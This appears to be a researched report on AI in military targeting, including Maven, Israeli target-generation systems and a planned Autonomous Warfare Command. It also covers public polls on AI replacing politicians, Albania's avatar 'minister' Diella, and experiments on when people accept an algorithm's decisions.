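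The Pentagon could have cleared this up months ago. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Independent investigators delivered their findings in April. A US official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the Pentagon then needed to look further because the failures went back years. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but that would be true even if the person had seen only Maven's recommendation.

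### Office work and GenAI.mil

Far more military staff use a general-purpose AI service than use Maven. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's official platform for commercial AI models, reached 1.5 million users in six months. In May, when the platform had 1.2 million users, Stanley told Congress that staff had also deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. He said the agents search federal law and offer guidance on the law of armed conflict, for example.

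Like the British figures for Copilot, these numbers don't separate trivial uses from important ones, or show whether anything a model wrote changed a commander's decision. About 30,000 people had received training by May, or one trained person for every 40 users. Rogelberg (2026) adds in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI and that the quality of the resulting work was still unproven.

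Small uses of AI could still matter when combined. A commander who never opens GenAI.mil may still receive ten papers in a day whose authors all asked the same model for the main risks. If the model overlooks a risk, all ten papers may omit it, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

### Israel's target lists

Other militaries besides the American one use AI this way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also describe Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with similar software. The clearest figures come from a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces, quoted in Tech Brew, who said that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously.

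At 50 targets a year, the army had about a week for each, while at 100 a day it has just over 14 minutes. Several teams can work at once, and commanders may approve fewer targets than the system can produce. But unless the army used only a small fraction of that output or hired hundreds of times as many reviewers, people must have spent much less time on each target. A wartime army would assign more people to targeting, so that time probably fell by less than these figures suggest, but hiring alone seems unlikely to have made up for a more than 700-fold increase in output.

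### A command for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon is reorganising around weapons that need less human direction. In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that he planned a "sub-unified command", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. On 30 September he announced a larger body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November with the timetable and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October.

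A human would therefore hold the post, and "autonomous" refers to the weapons. Congress must authorise a new unified combatant command, although the memo says that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if no law passes in time. The mission, as Vincent quotes it, is mainly to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces. Neither the mission nor the deadlines specify which decisions would stay with people. Existing policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), but officials still have to work out what level is appropriate for a thousand drones at once.

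Nichols, a military officer, proposes that commanders treat AI agents as subordinates, test them on real missions, and give them objectives they can pursue even when the commander is out of reach. Humans would "own the risk". This resembles existing practice, since commanders already answer for human subordinates they can't supervise at every moment. But a lieutenant who misuses that freedom can also be punished, and Nichols accepts that an AI agent is not answerable in this way, so under his proposal a general could be solely responsible for an attack that no human had considered.

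### Whether commanders decide or only approve

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The best reason to believe him is that approving targets is only a small part of command. Commanders also choose the objectives, set limits on the force and decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable. In July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Software could not then determine whether the president should stop, negotiate or look for different targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that targeting systems don't address whether more strikes will bring victory, and that leaders had confused targeting with winning.

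In Task & Purpose, the retired general David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and attacking targets from AI that controls it. The distinction is useful in principle, but support can become control without any change in the rules if the people with the power to refuse a recommendation almost never have time to find a reason to do so.

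At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI is increasingly identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Feldstein, one of the witnesses, later told O'Connor that operators' time to review intelligence was "exceedingly small". The other witnesses came from human rights groups, a policy institute and a university ethics centre, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Without a witness from the Pentagon, the hearing was unlikely to establish how long anyone had spent on a target in Iran.

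Arithmetic partly supports the witnesses. One officer spending two minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have needed more than 33 hours. At the campaign's average of 342 targets a day, the same officer would have needed more than 11 hours a day. But commanders can share this work with other officers, and they had probably approved many of the first targets before the war began. The number of strikes in a day therefore does not show how long people spent reviewing them.

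The recommendations may also be wrong. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading language models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Maven gives its model documents to work from, so its error rate could be much lower. More worryingly, they argue that staff can defer to a recommendation because it is fluent and gives precise coordinates, a form of automation bias.

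A commander can also control many strikes by setting rules for all of them, without studying each one. At Minab, a rule against bombing schools would not have helped, because the target records did not list a school. A rule requiring staff to look at a recent image of every fixed target probably would have. Insisting on that rule, and accepting the delay, would have been a more important decision than personally approving a thousand targets. The available evidence is consistent with commanders deciding the aims and limits of a campaign but often doing little more than approving individual targets. It is too thin to show how often they do either.

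### Records that would settle it

A draft amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require a report on AI errors, including false positives, and on whether any system selected or engaged targets without human oversight or confirmation. The report would show whether a system had acted without a human, but not whether an officer who confirmed targets had studied the evidence or simply approved everything on the screen.

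Investigators would need a log for each target showing when the recommendation appeared, which evidence the reviewer opened, how old the latest image was, how long the review took, and whether the reviewer changed or rejected the recommendation. Staff do much of this work inside Maven, so the software may already record some of this information. The Pentagon could publish totals without identifying any target.

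Rejection rates alone would be ambiguous. If officers rejected two of 1,000 recommendations, the software might be excellent or the officers might not be checking. Organisers of an exercise could test this by hiding 50 known errors, such as a clinic still labelled "barracks", among 1,000 recommendations and allowing only as much time as staff had in Iran. If the staff found 45, their approval would be a meaningful check on the software. If they found five, the software would in effect be choosing the targets, even though a human formally made the final decision.

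The military also needs to check what its strikes hit. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is not whether a human or a machine decides but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because other things, such as the number of strikes or the rules for them, may have changed at the same time. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare similar strikes with and without AI recommendations, using casualty counts that don't come only from the unit that fired.

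## Polls, votes and an AI with a minister's title

Polls conflict on whether the public accepts only human rulers. In one survey, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an AI, while in another, nearly four in five Britons rejected outright the idea of AI or robots deciding for politicians. Much of the disagreement comes from what each question offered and whom the pollsters asked.

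### Five surveys

The two oldest surveys come from the Center for the Governance of Change, a research centre at IE University in Spain. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* describes the first, and Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* describes the second. Both articles paraphrase the survey questions. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports surveys conducted in Britain through YouGov's online panel and in Japan through Rakuten Insight's, and gives the exact wording of its questions.

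The polling company Rasmussen surveyed young US voters for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank (The Washington Times, 2025). The Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public discussions about AI, ran the most international of the five. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* summarises its results.

| Survey | Date | People asked | What the question offered | Result |
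|---|---|---|---|---|
| IE University | January 2019 | 2,500 adults in seven European countries | AI making policy decisions instead of politicians | 25% preferred AI |
| IE University | Published May 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Fewer national parliamentarians, with an AI taking their seats | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| Pickering and colleagues | November 2024 | 990 people in Britain, 2,117 in Japan | "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | Average support out of 5: Britain 2.12, Japan 2.48 |
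| Pickering and colleagues | November 2024 | The same people | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | Average support out of 5: Britain 1.40, Japan 2.21 |
| Rasmussen for Heartland | 31 October to 2 November 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39 | An AI controlling most public policy decisions | 41% in favour |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 2025 | 1,052 people in 68 countries | Whether AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives | 38% agreed |

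### Help or replacement

People object less to a machine that helps politicians than to one that replaces them. Pickering and colleagues measured support on a scale from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). Few Britons actively wanted politicians replaced. Nearly four in five British respondents gave replacement a 1, and since the overall average was 1.40, the others must have averaged a little under 3, the middle of the scale.

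British graduates were more favourable than non-graduates to AI that helps MPs, and less favourable to AI that decides for them. In Japan, the average ratings for AI that helps politicians and AI that replaces them were much closer together. Japanese respondents may care less about the difference, but they also tend to choose the middle of the scale in surveys generally, which would shrink the gap. Pickering and colleagues excluded anyone who answered "don't know" or skipped a question used in the analysis, which removed a quarter of the British sample. The public may therefore be less decided than these averages suggest.

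Even AI help in government was unpopular in Britain, where almost half of respondents did not support it at all. By then, some ministers' statements contained text that looked AI-generated, and none of those statements disclosed the use of AI. Public disapproval evidently did not stop officials from using AI, perhaps because the public could not know they were using it. If public acceptance limits the use of AI in government, it can limit only the uses that people can see.

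### Some seats or most decisions

IE University's 2021 survey asked Europeans about replacing some of their politicians with an AI, though headlines said they wanted to replace their politicians. A parliament that gave 100 of its 600 seats to an AI, for example, would still have a large human majority. The question also combined cutting the number of parliamentarians with giving their seats to an AI that had access to respondents' data, so someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians might have said yes to both.

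The rise from 25% in 2019 to 51% in 2021 does not show that support doubled, because the two surveys used different questions and covered different countries. The 2019 question was about AI making policy decisions in place of politicians, a much bigger change than the one in the 2021 question.

Some of the national differences in 2021 were too large to be due to chance. Replacing legislators with AI was supported by 66% of respondents in Spain and 75% in China, but opposed by 69% in Britain and 60% in the United States. The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, or about 250 in each, so the margin of error for each country is around six points. The German result, 54% against, is within that margin of an even split. The Chinese figure is also hard to compare with the rest, because Chinese citizens do not choose their national legislature in competitive elections and so would lose less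 by replacing its members.

The American question went furthest. It described a proposal "to take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an AI "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". It began "If AI continues to improve", so respondents had to imagine a better AI without being told how much better. Pickering and colleagues also told people to think about how AI would advance "over the next few years", without specifying what it would be able to do. Critics told The Washington Times that at least six in ten respondents had still opposed such transfers of power. That figure is slightly too high for this question, since 41% supported the proposal and some of the other 59% were probably undecided.

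The 41% applies only to voters under 40. In IE University's 2021 survey, over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour, while most people over 55 were not. A poll of American voters of all ages would therefore probably have found less support. But age can't explain the whole difference from Britain. In the British data, support for replacement fell by about 0.01 points for each year of age, so a 25-year-old would score only about a quarter of a point higher than a 50-year-old, on a scale where the national average was 1.40.

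Heartland's sponsorship is a reason for caution too. Donald Kendal, who directs the think tank's Socialism Research Center, presented the result as evidence that young people think the current system is failing them. A sponsor with a message can choose questions that suit it. But "take power away from" is an unflattering description of the proposal, so the wording may not have raised support.

### Machines in command of armies

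Rasmussen also found that 35% of respondents supported giving an AI control of "all of the world's largest militaries". Support was 40% among those aged 18 to 24. Taken at face value, this suggests that young Americans are almost as willing to let an AI run armies as domestic policy.

But the question gave the purpose as "reducing the number of people who die from war" and mentioned no risk. It also put every major army under the same control, so none would have a major enemy to fight. People who said yes may have been endorsing world peace, and their answers are weak evidence of whether they would want an AI to command American troops against an army it did not control.

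Ilya Shapiro, a constitutional lawyer at the Manhattan Institute, doubted that even the youngest voters would accept robots choosing whom to kill without human involvement. He offered no data. A better poll would describe a situation like the air campaign against Iran, in which software recommends targets and an officer has a few minutes to approve each one. It could then ask whether people would accept the software's choice without the officer's approval, and whether their answer would change if the software killed fewer civilians than officers did.

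### Distrust of politicians

The people who ran these surveys mostly attribute support for AI to dissatisfaction with politicians. Diego Rubio, who directed IE University's centre in 2019, thought the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments, and Oscar Jonsson, a researcher on the 2021 survey, pointed to a long decline in belief in democracy. Kendal explained the American result similarly. If they are right, the polls measure how much people dislike their current politicians, and support for AI might fall if those politicians did better.

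The data from Pickering and colleagues do not fit this explanation well. If the explanation were right, people who distrust the government should be the most willing to replace politicians with AI. In Britain, trust in government had no detectable relationship with support for replacement. In Japan, people who trusted the government were somewhat *more* willing to hand over decisions. One possible reason is that a government would have to buy and supervise the AI, so people who distrust the government have grounds to distrust its AI too.

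Attitudes to AI were better predictors. People who found AI frightening were less willing to let it decide, and people who thought it beneficial were more willing. Even so, all the factors that Pickering and colleagues measured, from age to fear of AI, explained only about 13% of the variation in British support for replacement, and 27% of the variation in support for AI that helps MPs. Objections to replacement may therefore depend more on something the survey did not measure, such as a belief that only people should govern. The figures can't establish that, partly because so many respondents gave replacement the lowest possible score that there was little variation to explain.

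Among young American voters, 55% of conservatives and 28% of liberals supported AI control of most policy. Kendal attributed this gap to conservatives' more cynical view of institutions. The president was a Republican, so conservatives can't simply have been rejecting a government of the other party, though they may have distrusted civil servants or Congress. Right-leaning Britons were also more supportive, but Labour was in power when they answered, so opposition to the government may partly explain their support.

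In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. People choose their chatbot and can stop using it at any time, but many voted against the officials who govern them, and those officials can raise their taxes. The 38% who thought AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives were judging its technical capability. They were not asked to give it any power, and some might refuse.

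### Candidates who promised to use AI

Voters have had a few chances to act on such opinions. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril traces the idea of an AI candidate to 2017, when the Russian YouTuber Evgeny Rodionov started a petition to put a virtual assistant called Alisa on the ballot for president. He apparently never submitted the candidacy. Researchers in New Zealand presented a chatbot called SAM as a future politician, but it was last active on social media in March 2018, two years before the next general election.

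The first British test came in 2023, when the lawyer Andrew Gray stood in a parliamentary by-election in northern England. He promised to become a "superhuman Member of Parliament" by using Polis, a program that collects and sorts people's opinions, and won 99 of about 36,000 votes (0.3%). In the 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion with a chatbot called AI Steve and won 179 votes. The same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, claiming to put AI directly on the ballot, and won 327 of about 11,500 votes (2.8%).

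These shares are far smaller than the 41% in the American poll, but the comparison exaggerates the gap between what people say and what they do. Independents whom few voters have heard of usually lose badly whatever they promise. A fair test would compare the three men with similar independents who did not mention AI. A voter who would like an AI to set national policy might also see no point in electing a single MP who consults one.

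The candidates also offered different things. Gray's software was meant to tell him what his constituents wanted, so it was closer to an aid than a replacement. None of the three could point to a town or country that such a system had governed well, so a voter who doubted the system's competence could have rejected them and still been open to a more capable one. Even so, the results suggest that the enthusiasm for AI found in polls is too weak, or too conditional, to make many voters abandon established candidates.

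Governments can introduce an AI without asking voters. In March 2023 Romania presented Ion, an "AI councilor" that was supposed to analyse and summarise what Romanians wanted. The prime minister held a live "dialogue" with it that later turned out to be staged, and by early 2025 its website had stopped responding. Albania then gave a similar avatar the title of minister.

### How Diella became a minister

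In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced that his new cabinet would include Diella, an AI avatar that had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. Rama intended to put it in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, and promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

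President Bajram Begaj approved a 16-member cabinet that did not include Diella. His decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". When reporters asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). DW reports that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, so Diella was not legally a member of the cabinet.

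The government played a video of Diella in parliament on 18 September. Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reported that the script's answer to the legal objection was the claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

The uproar is weak evidence that Albanians reject machines in office, because the same opposition disputed the results of the May election and might have disrupted a human minister's debut as well. Nor is the appointment evidence that Albanians accept a machine in office. They had voted four months before Rama announced it, so it shows only what one prime minister was willing to do. A human minister in charge of procurement might have built up a following or disagreed with Rama in cabinet, but Diella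 left the power with him. This fits the rival explanation that incumbents control their own replacement, since a leader has little to lose by appointing a machine that takes no power from him.

### What Diella did

A month after the appointment, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in any decision. Besmir Semanaj, who has worked in IT for 17 years, told DW that it was "just a chatbot". The government had published nothing about Diella's training data, its code or the people who supervised it. In practice it helped people apply for government documents online, which reduces their contact with officials who might want a bribe, according to Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a January 2026 New York Times report. This is useful clerical work, but it does not require a minister.

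Koha also mentions a December 2025 analysis in which experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Rama was still describing Diella's work on tenders as a future role, and that the government had not fully explained how it would oversee that work. The experts may have credited Diella with the effects of other reforms.

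The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj objected that a minister must be accountable to citizens, which "no algorithm can be". Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, thought Diella's main function was to distract, because the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's programme. Kayser-Bril argues that officials who fix a tender for a bribe normally risk leaving evidence, but if software that nobody can inspect picks the winner, someone could alter the code or the training data to favour a company and leave no trace. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable. Whether that would address Kayser-Bril's objection depends on who does the auditing and whether they can see the code.

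The actor Anila Bisha sued the government, arguing that it had used her face and voice for the avatar without her consent (Shehu 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The government denies misusing her likeness.

### The agency behind it

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs most of the Albanian state's digital systems. Tirana Times reported that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced the findings of an investigation into rigged procurement at the agency on 16 December 2025, and that two senior officials were under house arrest. Weeks earlier, a pro-Kremlin website had spread false stories about Diella.

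Prosecutors accuse senior officials of steering tenders to a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported in August 2026 that the agency's director, its deputy director and the owners of two technology companies faced charges but had not been indicted. Authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash. Prosecutors were still investigating the agency in September, when Diella completed its first year, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

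The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and nobody has shown that anyone tampered with the software. But the case still weakens Rama's argument that Diella is incorruptible because it has no cousins to favour and no use for money. The people at AKSHI who control it could still favour relatives or take bribes. An AI's evaluations of tenders can be no more trustworthy than the people who can change its instructions, unless someone independent of them checks the results.

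### Diella in late 2026

Diella kept its title through 2026. At the UN General Assembly in September, Rama called it an "instrument" and said its purpose was to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). On 10 November, at a peace forum in Paris, he announced the more ambitious aim of carrying out public procurement entirely with AI, as 24 ore's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje* reported. A week later Diella, still called a "virtual minister", presented a new centralised procurement system in a video, according to 24 ore's *Më pak burokraci*.

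Rama's economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has a less ambitious target. She wants to bring AI into procurement by autumn of next year, probably 2027, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government announcement from the Media and Information Agency. This implies that the AI appointed as minister for procurement had still not started that work more than a year after its appointment.

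The government also planned to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* explains that the assistants would brief members on sessions they had missed and suggest what to say in debates. If members came to rely on them, the assistants could influence Albanian politics more than Diella has, even without a ministerial title.

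Rama hopes Albanians will accept AI in procurement after they have seen it work. At the launch of the procurement system, he promised a second avatar, Gjoni, to handle a series of procurement processes. He hoped that once the two avatars had much more control over the process, people would be convinced that the winners had won fairly and the losers had deserved to lose, since the losers could check the records one by one (Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*).

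If an AI eventually scored tenders and the losing bidders, after reading the records, appealed less often than they had under human officials, that would be evidence that people with money at stake accepted its scoring. In Albania, however, a fall in appeals might only mean that bidders were afraid. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of AKSHI's tenders.

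## Experiments on what makes people accept a machine's decision

Edi Rama hopes that Albanians will accept AI in procurement once they have seen it work. If he is right, and people elsewhere are similar, public opinion will keep humans in office only as long as people doubt that machines do the job better. Polls can't settle this, but researchers can test it by changing what randomly chosen people know or experience.

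A good test would independently vary who decides and how good the decisions are. If people cared only about results, they would accept a machine as readily as an equally good official. If they preferred the official by the same margin however good the machine was, acceptance would be a ground of authority separate from capability. Researchers have mostly varied only one of these factors, or changed both together, so no single experiment distinguishes between these cases.

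### When a machine does the same task

In an early experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked people to judge European Union decision-making by politicians, by AI alone, or by politicians using AI. People tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. They gave politicians with and without AI similar ratings for process and results, but thought politicians alone were the most democratic. This fits the later British polling, in which people objected more to AI replacing human decision-makers than to AI helping them.

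In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described 12 tasks involved in running public discussions of policy, such as recruiting a balanced group, summarising contributions and checking facts. They varied only whether people or AI did each task. Each of 1,850 Germans read six descriptions, three with people doing the task and three with AI. When AI did the task, interest in taking part fell by 0.30 points. This was only about 0.15 standard deviations, because answers varied widely (the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, was 1.98 points). Ratings of the discussion's quality fell by about 0.22 standard deviations.

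This "AI penalty" was much smaller among people who thought well of AI. For someone who rates AI's benefits one standard deviation above average and its risks one below, the published estimates imply a penalty of about 0.03 points, a tenth of the average penalty. Most of the penalty may therefore come from doubts about how AI would perform, since a belief that only humans should run democratic discussions ought to persist among people who think AI is useful and safe. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and people who object to AI on principle may also call it risky.

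Respondents' doubts about AI did not closely follow how good it was at each task. They disliked having AI summarise and organise arguments, which researchers consider one of its more promising uses, but rated it about the same as people at fact-checking, where Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected it to do worse. Perhaps respondents felt that whoever summarises a discussion decides whose voice counts. They had also only read about the AI, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that direct experience might explain why people in an earlier study were more satisfied with AI facilitation than with human facilitation.

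### Faster service and less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested a case in which a machine improves the service. They start from principal-agent theory, which concerns what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully supervise. They treat the public as the ultimate principal and AI as a new kind of agent. The public could lose control because nobody can understand the AI's decisions, because the government can no longer manage without the AI, or because citizens cannot effectively challenge it.

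The 1,198 British participants each read three descriptions of how the state might handle tax returns, welfare claims and risk assessment in bail decisions. For each topic, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions. The table summarises the tax versions and gives average answers across all three topics. The control scale runs from 1 to 7, and higher numbers mean a stronger sense of losing control.

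| Version | The tax office in the description | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Officials check returns by hand, slowly and with some mistakes | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI benefits | AI checks returns in seconds, and refunds arrive sooner | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | The remaining staff can no longer check or replace the AI | Below the human version | 5.43 |
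| Benefits and contestability | Officials approve the AI's decisions unread, and appeals are difficult | Below the human version | 5.36 |
| Benefits and assessability | The manufacturer keeps the rules secret | Below the human version | 5.43 |

People trusted the government more when AI provided a faster service, but they also felt less in control. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger in this combination "failure by success". Early savings in time and money make AI popular, so the government uses more of it and lets experienced staff go. Later the public discovers that officials can't explain the system, correct it or manage without it, and trust falls. By then it is hard to go back, because the experienced staff have left.

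Preferences about further use of AI followed the same pattern. About 45% of those who read the human version wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% of those who read only about AI's benefits. The second group may have seen less need for more AI because the system they read about already gave them most of what they wanted. Among those who read one of the three warnings, between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI.

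Wuttke and colleagues compared answers to different descriptions on a single occasion, so they measured how people react to hearing about the later stage. They did not follow anyone through this sequence, and the experiment does not show that governments will go through it. The warnings were also strongly worded. One version of the tax case ended with officials trapped in a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus".

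The warnings described bad results as well as lost control. In the tax case, the dependent office made errors with self-employed people's returns that it could not explain, the office without proper appeals left mistakes uncorrected, and critics suspected the secretive office of favouring the wealthy. Wuttke and colleagues did not include a version in which human officials had the same faults. People would probably feel powerless if human tax inspectors used secret rules and refused appeals, so the large effects of the warnings can't be attributed to a dislike of machines.

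The comparison between the human version and the benefits version is more informative, but it is also confounded. The human office was slow and made mistakes, so a faster human office might have raised trust just as much. But people's sense of control fell even though the service had improved, so better performance evidently did not give them everything they wanted from government.

In the contestability version of the tax case, a human auditor still officially signed every assessment but had become "a mere rubber stamp". Across the three subjects, people who read that decisions could not really be challenged felt almost as powerless as those who read the other warnings. A human signature seems to offer little reassurance to people who know that nobody has read the decision. The public might therefore support keeping humans in office only while it believes that they really make the decisions.

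### Experience and information

Wuttke and colleagues' participants only had to imagine an AI in charge, but Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave people a brief experience of one. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises their experiment, in which more than 1,500 workers had either a human manager or an algorithm as their boss.

Margalit and Raviv offered American workers on an online marketplace for small jobs a choice between a job that paid $3 and sounded demanding, and a duller one that paid $1. The researchers assigned the jobs at random, but made it appear that a named member of staff or an algorithm had judged which job suited each worker. Both jobs involved the same work, reading eight expert comments and rating how positive they were. Some workers read mostly favourable comments about AI, some read mostly unfavourable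 ones, and others read comments about fashion.

Several days later, in a survey that seemed to come from a different employer, the researchers asked the workers whether algorithms should replace human decision-makers in policy areas such as police patrols, parole and food stamps. Having an algorithmic boss had made workers less satisfied with their assignment and reduced their effort, but it barely changed their views on AI in government. The estimated effects on the researchers' index of support ranged from 0.001 to 0.010, and the margins of error allow for an effect of up to about 0.03. Reading favourable comments about AI raised support by about 0.044.

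The weak effect of experience does not show that good performance fails to persuade people, because the algorithm chose no better than the human staff. Chance determined both sets of assignments, so workers learned what it was like to have an algorithm as a boss but not whether it made good decisions. The experiment therefore did not test Rama's prediction, which is about people who watch a machine make better decisions than officials did.

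The comments included claims about AI's performance. Workers who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Favourable comments also made people who had been sceptical of AI more favourable towards it. Unfavourable comments reduced support by 8 points. When Margalit and Raviv asked which comment was most convincing, 26% of those who had read favourable ones chose a comment about AI's accuracy, while only about 7% chose one about human inconsistency.

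These were expert opinions rather than measured results, so the workers' attitudes responded to what they had heard about AI's performance. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such effects can fade over months. Margalit and Raviv ran their experiment in February 2023, when Republicans and Democrats held similar views and only 15% of the workers knew of ChatGPT. Opinions may be firmer now, and Margalit described the chance to build agreement across parties as "perhaps only a temporary one".

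Information also had little effect on support for AI in decisions about punishment, such as parole, where support was initially lowest. People may hold a fixed view that a human should decide whether someone goes free. Or they may think an error there would do more harm than sending a building inspector to the wrong place, and therefore want much stronger evidence than a few comments. Acceptance would be independent of the AI's performance only under the first explanation.

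### Paying for a say

*Outcomes or participation?* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023) reports the full results of the tax experiment in which people could pay for a say in who received their money. The 98 participants each owed 30 of the 100 units they had earned, but nobody checked whether they paid.

Participants paid an average of 4.3 units when the recipient was chosen at random. They paid 8.2 when the most popular recipient got everything, 10.9 when the top three shared the money, and 11.5 when every recipient got a share in proportion to its support. On average, they were willing to give up more than 4 units to leave the random system.

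People's willingness to pay for a say depended mostly on the result they expected. It rose by about 1.4 units for each recipient that a participant found acceptable and expected to be among the three most popular. For a participant who found none of the expected winners acceptable, the estimate was 1.1 units, too small to distinguish from zero.

If people generally want a say in order to get the results they prefer, their acceptance of a machine's decisions may depend on the results. A citizen who votes mainly to send money to the hospital has less reason to insist on voting if a machine reliably sends it there. But she might still want a vote as insurance, in case the machine's priorities or her own later change. The experiment lasted only one session, so participants had no reason to consider that.

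Engel and colleagues also report that having a say raised tax payments independently of the results people expected. Their main evidence is that the differences in payments between the systems stayed exactly the same after they controlled for how many expected winners each participant found acceptable. But this control could not have changed the differences, whatever motivated people, because every participant stated a payment under all four systems and their acceptable number of winners was the same under each.

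The systems also differed in where the money was likely to go. Random choice could send it to the army or the tax authority, which few participants found acceptable, while a vote would probably send most or all of it to popular recipients such as the Red Cross and the local hospital. People may therefore have paid more tax under voting only because they expected the money to be better used. Another estimate implies that even someone who accepted none of the ten recipients would have paid at least four units more under each voting system. This suggests that people also value having a say in itself, but the evidence is weak because almost everyone accepted the Red Cross or the hospital.

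### When people lose

Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a political result they dislike "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent by helping losers understand the people who outvoted them.

Researchers asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had earlier talked with an AI interviewer for around 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half used a display that positioned other participants by the AI's predictions of their views and included voice recordings and excerpts from their interviews. The researchers told each participant that all three decisions had gone against them.

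Among people who had not done the interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations. It raised willingness to comply by only 0.34 standard deviations, a result that could more easily be due to chance. Support for the policies did not measurably change. People therefore became more trusting of a decision they still disliked, which is hard to explain if acceptance depends only on getting good results.

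The display helped much less if people had already told the AI their own views. The estimates imply that it raised these people's trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they had invested more in the process and so reacted worse when they lost. Some participants also judged the process by its result. One said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy".

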